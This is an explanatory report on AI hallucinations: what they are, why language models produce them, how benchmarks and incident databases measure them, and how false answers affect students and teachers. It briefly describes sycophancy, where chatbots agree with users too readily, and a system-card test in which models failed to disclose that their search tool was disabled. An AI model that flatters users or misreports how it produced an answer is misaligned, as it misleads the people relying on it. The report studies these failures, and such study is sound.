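# Harms from AI hallucinations in education, research, healthcare and public policy

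## What is a hallucinated output, and when does it count as a harm?

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact but that is false or absent from the material the user supplied. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by calculating which words are likely to come next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. A hallucinated sentence has the same fluent grammar and assured tone as a correct one, so readers cannot identify it from the writing alone.

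In November 2025, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance.

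Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate confident errors from openly uncertain answers, but only four had done so in their own work. The definition above excludes openly uncertain answers. "I am not sure, but perhaps 1987" may be wrong, but it is not a hallucination, because the stated doubt gives the reader a cue to check it.

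The second half of the definition, about supplied material, matters most for summaries and records. An AI scribe, software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, may write that a patient does not smoke when nobody mentioned smoking. Even if the statement is true, it is a hallucination because nothing in the consultation supports it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of the reverse, in which a passage lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Whether that answer is an error depends on whether the user was asking about the passage or about the real world.

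### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal settings to make its predictions match a very large collection of text as closely as possible. In post-training, they use examples and ratings to adjust the model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the PGGB paper, traced hallucination to both stages.

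Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true sentences from the training text and half random falsehoods. Use the model as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The share that lands on the wrong side is the misclassification rate. The theorem is then

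rate of false output ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their frequency in the training distribution. For birthdays both subtractions are small, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if the model's probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones, it must produce many false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was correct.

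Models are especially prone to these errors on rare facts. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, in a single obituary for instance, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Models seldom get spelling or country capitals wrong, because spelling follows rules and capitals appear often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, gives a pet's birthday as an example of a fact that can't be predicted from patterns.

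References fit this explanation less well. Authors publicise their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few references should be one-off facts, yet models have long invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 version that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they do not test this.

Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", but according to the 2025 paper, the way models are scored discourages this. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. If a test instead deducted three points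 for each error, answering would raise the expected score only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be right.

An experiment in the 2026 paper measured this conflict by having models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the safer version lower, which gives developers an incentive to reject such a fix. The paper has no evidence on whether any developer has done so for this reason.

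Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though few people would find it useful. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models.

Some false answers disappear when the question is rephrased in certain ways. People make similar errors, and those who know the story of Noah will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Other false answers persist however the user words the question, and Kim and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for these. A model that gives the same answer to several versions of a question may therefore be consistently wrong.

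### Kinds of error

An invented case helps to keep the kinds of error apart. A clinic manager asks a chatbot whether patients on a certain blood-pressure drug need regular kidney tests. The answer could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work that does not exist | The answer cites a 2021 trial that nobody ran |
| Misattributed reference | A citation that gives a real work or author the wrong title, authors, journal or date | The trial is real, but the answer credits it to another team |
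| Unsupported citation | A citation to a real work that does not say what the answer cites it for | The trial is real, but it measured headaches and not kidney function |
| Invented event or finding | An occurrence or result that never happened | The answer states that one patient in fifty had kidney trouble, a figure with no origin |
| Omission | A needed fact or warning that the output leaves out | The dose is right, but a warning for pregnant patients is missing |

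A count of hallucinations should exclude omissions, because leaving something out is not making a false statement. An omission can do as much damage as a hallucination, and finding one requires a checker to know what a complete answer would contain.

Published counts of bad references do not always distinguish between the first two rows. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates papers that do not exist from real papers with corrupted details. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, applies one label to both, classing a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details, including title, authors, venue and year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, requires verifiably fabricated details, so a reference that merely lacks an author or a venue does not count. The same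 reference list could yield different totals under these rules. None of them covers unsupported citations, because every bibliographic detail can be correct even when the cited paper does not say what it is cited for.

Poor judgement is one of three other problems that resemble hallucination. For example, a chatbot may get every fact about a drug right and still recommend it to a patient who should take something else. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* likewise distinguishes hallucination from errors that can arise even when a model's internal picture of the world is correct.

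Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to separate from hallucination. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes it as a tendency to agree with users too readily, because training rewards agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classifies it as a type of hallucination, and *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that the two have the same mathematical form, except that the objective is agreement in flattery and fluency in hallucination. Looking at the output is more useful for tracing harm. If the manager calls kidney tests a waste of money and the chatbot agrees, that is flattery. If the chatbot also cites a non-existent trial in support, the trial is a hallucination, whatever prompted it.

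Deliberate disinformation differs from hallucination because the falsehood comes from a person rather than the model. If a drug seller tells a model to write up a fake trial, the model produces what he requested, and he is responsible for the deceit.

### From output to damage

A model's false statement counts as a harm only when a person accepts it, someone acts on it, and damage follows.

The best evidence for the first step is a saved conversation with the question, the answer, the model's name and the date. A false citation in a finished document is weaker evidence, since people also garble references on their own. Asking the question again later proves little because identical prompts can produce different outputs, as *Irresponsible Counselors* notes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates, all wrong.

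Acceptance leaves traces such as pasted text, an email or later testimony. It often involves automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Action requires a dated decision, such as a prescription, a grade or a vote, and some sign that the false part influenced it. If an official adds an invented study to a policy that ministers have already settled, the official has accepted the output, but the study did not lead to the policy. The last step requires an identifiable loss and good reason to think it would not have happened anyway. This is especially hard to show in medicine, where the person who consulted the chatbot may already have been ill.

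A documented harm is damage to an identifiable person, institution or decision, with evidence for each step linking it to a false output. An exposure is a false output that reached a record, publication or decision-maker but has not been shown to cause damage. A plausible harm is damage that tests or reasoning suggest could follow from a false output, but for which there is no real case.

In the clinic example, the fabricated trial's supposed finding might be that patients can skip kidney tests in their first year on the drug. If a researcher gets that answer while testing chatbots and no clinic uses it, the harm is plausible. If the manager pastes it into the clinic's guideline, it becomes an exposure, and it remains one, however alarming the text, until someone finds out what happened to the patients. If a patient misses a test because of the guideline and loses kidney function that the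 test would have saved, and the records show each of these steps, the harm is documented. But if the clinic had already dropped the tests for lack of staff, the false trial would not have caused the injury.

The grade measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the loss. A small financial loss, such as a clinic's cost of withdrawing and reprinting a guideline, can therefore still be a documented harm.

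### What incident databases count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. The OECD has no separate category for exposure. A false guideline that a colleague corrects in time is a near miss and so a hazard, but one that nobody corrects or investigates could be either a hazard or an incident.

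Researchers at Gothenburg University made up an eye disease, "bixonimania", and posted fake papers about it, and several chatbots then described it as real. The OECD's public monitor labels its entry on the case, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an "incident" because such misinformation can harm people. The entry names nobody who was harmed, so on the three grades the case is an exposure at most. It is also a borderline hallucination, since the chatbots repeated a falsehood that the researchers had planted. The OECD labels *Persistent AI Hallucinations Highlight Risks in Critical Applications*, a general warning about false output in law and accounting, a "hazard", which matches plausible harm.

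Language models assign these labels. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and the OECD does not independently verify the stories. Coverage that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event. The page gives two figures for the daily yield, about 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

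By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, described as an "automated media discourse monitor", listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Its entries for 1 December included a forecast of collapsing asset prices, faked romantic photographs of two South Korean actors, and a lawsuit by parents over Google's AI in schools, which the monitor counted as an incident based on the allegations. The total is very weak evidence about hallucination. The front page also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could reflect safer systems or more news about AI.

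The AI Incident Database is a separate public collection whose editors acknowledge that its counts are incomplete. It too relies on press reports, and TIME attributed part of the recent rise in the database's numbers to greater media attention. The count also depends on how much the editors search. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 109 new entries from February to April 2026, many of them found by looking for older cases that the database had missed, especially in the non-English press. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to process the same database's reports, so it has the same gaps.

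Companies could fill some of those gaps, but they have reason not to. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in court. Counts based on press reports also miss unpublicized cases, such as a patient who follows a wrong answer at home or a clinic that corrects its guideline without announcing it. Press reports do not show how many answers people received and used over the same period, so nobody can calculate a rate from these counts.

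## How often do current models make things up?

Unlike incident counts based on press reports, tests put a known number of questions to a known model. As of late 2026, the leading models' hallucination rates on these tests range from about 4% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the tests ask, what they count as a hallucination, and whether the model may search the web or decline to answer.

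### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Models have to recall the answers from training. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test to penalise wrong answers and leave refusals unpunished. It produces three scores:

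accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one. Its denominator is unusual because it leaves out every question the model got right.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or declined on the other 9%, which makes its hallucination rate 12/21, or about 57%. The 12% and 57% figures both fairly describe the same result, but the first is a share of all questions and the second is a share of only those the model did not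 answer correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It therefore answered less than about 4% of all questions wrongly, at most roughly a third of Fable's figure. But it also gave fewer correct answers than Fable. Versions of Fable 5.2 had the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't have been much above 65%.

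Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it weights them equally. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable's score falls from 67 to 79 − (3 × 12) = 43. A hypothetical, more cautious model with 60% right and 2% wrong would then score 54, although its ordinary net score of 58 is lower than Fable's.

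A low hallucination rate alone shows little about a model's knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the test's earlier version, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Developers can also make a model answer more often. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

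Even so, scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers right, but its net score of 20 implies that it got 37% wrong. In September the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got about 24% wrong. Version 1.1 of the test then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 12% for Fable 5.2 understates the improvement. Models did about equally well on the published and secret questions, which is some evidence that they had not simply memorised the published ones.

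### What the laboratories report

Developers publish their own safety test results in documents called system cards. For the hallucination test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counted how often the new model made any error, and how often it repeated the flagged one. A reply that declined to answer would presumably pass, since it would contain no false statement. The description of the test does not specify whether the model could search. OpenAI warns that it chose conversations especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

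OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and had restored the original ones by the next evening. Astra had the lower rate in both sets of figures, but its improvement over Sol was about two-thirds using the original figures and nearly four-fifths using the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card contained "barely any details about the evaluation" and didn't give the number of test items.

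Astra's error rate on flagged conversations is not comparable with OpenAI's older figures for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another model with web access checked the responses for factual errors.

Rates also depend on whether the tester counts claims or whole responses. In August 2025, OpenAI measured both on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on:

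| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these numbers, the thinking version of GPT-5 made about one incorrect claim for every three responses, although only one response in twenty had a major incorrect claim. o3 made about one incorrect claim per response. All four models are now old, so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the two ways of counting can differ.

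Newer system cards also include tests for false statements that models make about their own work. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that needed a web search but disabled the search tool, then checked whether the final message disclosed this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without that disclosure, users can easily mistake an answer from memory for one the model looked up.

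Some developers publish less than others about how often their models hallucinate. Google would not disclose the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*. Even when a developer publishes good results, they may not match users' experience. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with strong benchmark scores, developers who tried it complained of more hallucination, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

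### Why one model gets very different scores

Reported hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, vary widely. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a rate of 1.4% on a test by the company Vectara. OpenAI reported that the thinking version hallucinated in 4.5% of its claims. In the experiment described earlier, Kalai and colleagues recorded wrong answers to about 44% of factual questions.

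Differences between the tasks explain most of the gap. Vectara's test checks answers against a supplied text that contains the facts the model needs. In OpenAI's test, the model could browse the web, and many everyday requests don't require obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues asked for specific facts, which the model had to remember or guess. The three tests may also have used different versions of GPT-5, which could account for part of the gap.

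Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for answering from a supplied document, from an image, from memory and with a search tool. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, which is the average of its four results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lists the model's scores as 69.0% for supplied documents and 46.1% for images, so it must have averaged about 80% on memory and search. These scores measure accuracy, and a model can lose accuracy without inventing anything, so the shortfall from 100% is not a hallucination rate.

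Models can also improve faster on one kind of task than on another. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on the search test and by 35% on the memory test. Accuracy on another memory test, SimpleQA Verified, rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. It has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. About three-quarters of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can summarise a contract faithfully. Citations, medical advice and clinical notes each need their own tests.

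### Being right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model answers the same question correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model tried each prompt six times, without search or other tools, and a refusal counted as a failure.

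The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on each try, and its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it failed nearly every time. Its chance of getting four out of four tries right on the same prompt was 97.5%, and its chance of getting at least one right was 97.9%. Because its errors were concentrated, it was much more likely to succeed 16 times in a row than if they had fallen at random, which would have given it only a 70% chance.

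Asking again would therefore seldom correct one of Astra's wrong answers. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from prompts that a model always failed, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. A user who asks twice and compares the answers has a fair chance of noticing an error that the model makes only some of the time, but may get the same wrong answer twice if the model always fails the prompt.

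These figures are not hallucination rates for ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on their panel had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. People make such mistakes too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four human testers named a real treaty.

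Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The rates were lower with a second AI judge, but the order was the same. A plain error count that includes these openly uncertain answers overstates hallucination more for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label doubt in correct answers, so the study can't show whether doubt is a useful sign of error.

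### From an error rate to a number of harms

An error rate is one of four quantities needed to estimate harm:

expected harmful errors = answers × error rate × share accepted unchecked × share acted on with damage

Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. The share accepted unchecked is thus a share of the false answers, and the last share applies only to false answers that someone has accepted. The numbers in this example are invented:

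| Situation | Answers per year | Error rate | Accepted unchecked | Acted on with damage | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000,000 | 10% | 20% | 1% | 200 |
| New model, same use | 1,000,000 | 4% | 50% | 1% | 200 |
| New model, more use | 3,000,000 | 4% | 50% | 1% | 600 |

The new model makes 60% fewer errors per answer. Because it is usually right, people check it less carefully, and in the second row this cancels the whole gain. When use then triples, so does the number of harmful errors, although the risk per answer is the same in all three rows. Even if people kept checking as carefully as before, three million answers would produce 240 harmful errors, more than the old model did.

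The total rises whenever the other three quantities, multiplied together, grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, which is 2.5 in this example. Even then, the new model may be no worse for its users, because they also get 2.88 million correct answers a year, up from 900,000. Some of them might otherwise have relied on a worse source.

Benchmarks estimate only the error rate, and only for their own questions. Test designers often pick hard or error-prone questions, which raises the rate above what people would see in routine use. Model settings can have the opposite effect. OpenAI notes in its launch post, as Forlini reported, that its scores are the maximum at any effort level, while many people use faster and cheaper versions. On Kelly and colleagues' simple prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna differed by 23 percentage points on a single try.

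An error rate counts a wrong film date the same as a wrong drug dose. It also doesn't show how easy the errors are to notice. If a developer removes the absurd errors and leaves the plausible ones, the error rate falls, but people accept a larger share of the remaining errors without checking. Researchers have to watch people use the answers to measure that share, and find out what happened to them afterwards to measure any resulting harm.

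## What happens to students and teachers who rely on false answers?

A student who relies on a chatbot's false answer may come to believe it, or may lose marks for handing it in. A student who never used a chatbot can also suffer if a teacher trusts a false answer about who wrote an essay. Researchers have studied the effect on learning in experiments, measuring how well people did after using a chatbot's wrong answers, but the evidence on penalties and false accusations comes from individual cases.

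### Wrong answers and ready-made answers

In an experiment published in PNAS in 2025, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. As The Hechinger Report described from a 2024 draft, teachers first reviewed a maths lesson they had already taught. Each class then practised problems in one of three ways before taking a test without help. One group used GPT Base, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a chat interface similar to ChatGPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The researchers ran four of these 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic.

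| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

GPT Base answered the maths problems correctly only about half the time. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its step-by-step method 42% of the time. A wrong solution that a chatbot presents as right is a hallucination, even if it contains no invented source or event.

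These errors may have contributed to the 17% drop, but the experiment can't show by how much. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. The researchers gave it the correct solutions, which removed most of its errors, and told it not to reveal those solutions. Either change could explain why its users kept up with the pupils who had no AI. To isolate the effect of errors, the experiment would have needed another group, such as one using a chatbot that always gave correct answers. The researchers think pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", because many of them simply asked it for the answer. In surveys, pupils said they did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less.

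A later trial nearly provided the missing group. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory. Two-thirds of them could use a GPT model while studying and doing an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam. The model's answers on the Python assignment were almost always correct. Of the 54 Python students with access, 28 mostly asked for final answers without trying the problems first. They scored higher on the assignment than students without AI but gained little or nothing in the exam. Being given correct answers therefore seems enough to prevent learning, though these students chose to work this way and might have learned less anyway.

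The model made more mistakes in game theory. Of the 158 game theory students with access to it, the researchers classed 24 as error-correctors, meaning they had replaced a wrong answer from the model with a right one. This group did better in the exam than students without AI. Correcting errors may have helped them learn, but they may have been stronger students to begin with. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to question the model or try a problem before asking it.

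### Tutors with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues measured the effect of false answers more directly by programming a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, the 177 participants also had an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

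Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none. Women and participants who knew little about statistics had larger drops in accuracy. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors.

The 15% figure may understate how many people noticed errors, because some could have seen one without reporting it. The accuracy figures come from practice problems that people worked on with the chatbot at hand, so part of the drop could reflect copying. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning and participants' confidence in their own ability. Their study was quasi-experimental, meaning they did not assign people to the comparison groups entirely at random.

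*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in mathematics with a very different result. The researchers gave 252 learners twelve problems and one of four kinds of feedback: always correct, wrong half the time, always wrong, or none. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson. Both the always-correct and always-wrong groups improved more than the group without feedback. The researchers suggest that people in the always-wrong group spotted the errors and thought harder about the problems. This group spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion than learners without feedback.

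Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant gain. Learners soon notice when feedback is always wrong, but when only some of it is wrong they have to judge each piece separately. Real chatbots are closer to the mixture, so the gain in the always-wrong group is little reassurance. Learners in this trial also had an advantage over those in Li's, because they had just worked through a problem and could compare the feedback with their own answer. A beginner asking what a statistical term means may have nothing to compare the reply with.

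Children can sometimes spot errors too. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary-school pupils in Years 3 to 5 do mathematics with a ChatGPT-powered robot, and most could tell its correct responses from its incorrect ones.

In a follow-up experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Participants adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant warnings don't help learners tell good answers from bad ones, and may lead them to stop using the chatbot. Shorter responses helped participants detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

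### Errors in course feedback and teaching materials

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study, gives some idea of how often students meet false answers in ordinary study, which experiments with planted errors can't show. It covers 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz problems. In 13 of them, or 4%, the student followed incorrect advice and got the wrong answer. In another nine, the student ignored incorrect advice and got the right one. Correct advice often failed to help. Students still answered wrongly in 66 conversations where they followed it and 46 where they ignored it. False output therefore accounted for a small share of the failures.

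False content can also come from the university, when staff give students a chatbot or use one to write feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI-written feedback on statistics exams, divides the errors by how easily a student could spot them. If the feedback marks €0.30 wrong when the answer key has 30 cents, the student will probably realise that the answer was right. A fluent but wrong explanation of a statistical concept is harder to catch, and the evaluators expected such explanations to do more lasting damage, though they did not test this on students.

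The evaluators counted fewer than five hallucinations, one of which added birds and fish to a table about owners of cats and dogs. Their count is low partly because they listed wrong explanations separately. Wrong explanations are hallucinations too, and in a statistics course they probably do more harm than invented table entries.

AI course assistants have made similar errors when helping students in computer science courses. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) includes a conversation in which the assistant misread a formula and gave the student the wrong result. Students who ask for help are often already confused, which makes them less able to notice the error. A human teaching assistant who is unsure can recheck the work or ask the lecturer.

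Researchers at the University of Wollongong in Australia studied SmartTest, a chatbot that gave law students feedback. They replayed cases of poor feedback using newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025. The newer models were not consistently better, and some of their responses were less accurate. Those models are old now, but the test shows that an upgrade doesn't necessarily fix the particular errors found in a course.

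All these cases are exposures, because students received false or inaccurate teaching but nobody traced a lost mark or a lasting misunderstanding to it. A pharmacology course avoided exposing students by having staff review the AI's feedback first. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* reports that nearly half of the AI's drafts in this pilot needed correction. The major errors were omissions of safety information, not hallucinations, so a reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed them.

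### Tutors that help, and how long the effects last

A model's errors matter less when someone checks its messages. In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, and could edit each message before a pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, about one in 700. One draft asked a pupil to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the number to 3. Pupils tutored by the supervised AI did as well as those tutored by humans alone.

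The error rate is far below GPT Base's 50%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because GPT Base had to solve whole problems, while many tutoring messages are just questions to the pupil and contain little that could be false. The trial also provides little evidence about how pupils would do without a tutor watching, although the tutors' fact-checking can't explain much of the result because there were so few errors to remove.

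Other AI tutors have had less success. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes the evidence on AI tutors so far as discouraging, partly because students given a general-purpose chatbot tend to ask it for answers. A skilled human tutor finds the gaps in a student's understanding, gets the student to respond and adapts to the responses. The paper examines how developers could design an AI tutor to do the same.

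Students can benefit from ordinary chatbots despite the risk of false answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without help immediately afterwards, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. These scores already include the effect of any false answers the students received, so on average that effect did not outweigh the benefit.

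Most of the evidence on false answers covers less than a week. Yi and colleagues gave their exam at the end of a single study session. Steinbach and colleagues compared scores before and after each lesson, and left long-term effects to future research. None of these experiments shows a student still believing a chatbot's false answer a month later, or getting a worse final grade because of one. Either could happen, particularly if later lessons build on the mistake, but teachers, textbooks and exams give students many chances to correct it.

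### Penalties for invented sources

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the kinds of hallucination that students mentioned most often were problems with citations and fabricated information. Some students mistakenly thought of AI as a system that retrieves records from a database, which would only cite books that exist.

A dispute at Hingham High School in Massachusetts shows what can happen when students rely on false answers. In autumn 2023, a pupil and his partner chose to make a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for an American history course. According to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024), a ruling in the resulting case of Harris v. Adams, the pupils pasted text from an AI tool made by Grammarly into their script. The script's first footnote cited *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball*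 by Robert Lee, a book that does not exist. Another cited a non-existent book by "Jane Doe", a name Americans use for an unidentified woman.

The first evidence against the pupils came from Turnitin, a service that checks student work, rather than from the invented books. Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated. The teacher then looked at the document's editing history, which showed large blocks of pasted text. The pupil had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The teacher also found at least three books in the source list that she could not verify. According to the head of the department, the pupil admitted using Grammarly to write portions of the script.

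The school gave him zero for his notes and script, together worth 50 points. He had to attend a Saturday detention and start again alone on a new topic, for which he scored 65. He finished the year with a C-plus. The teacher calculated that he would have got a B-minus if she had marked the original work only on quality. The National Honor Society, which recognises high-achieving pupils, rejected him in March 2024 but admitted him that October, after the school let him reapply.

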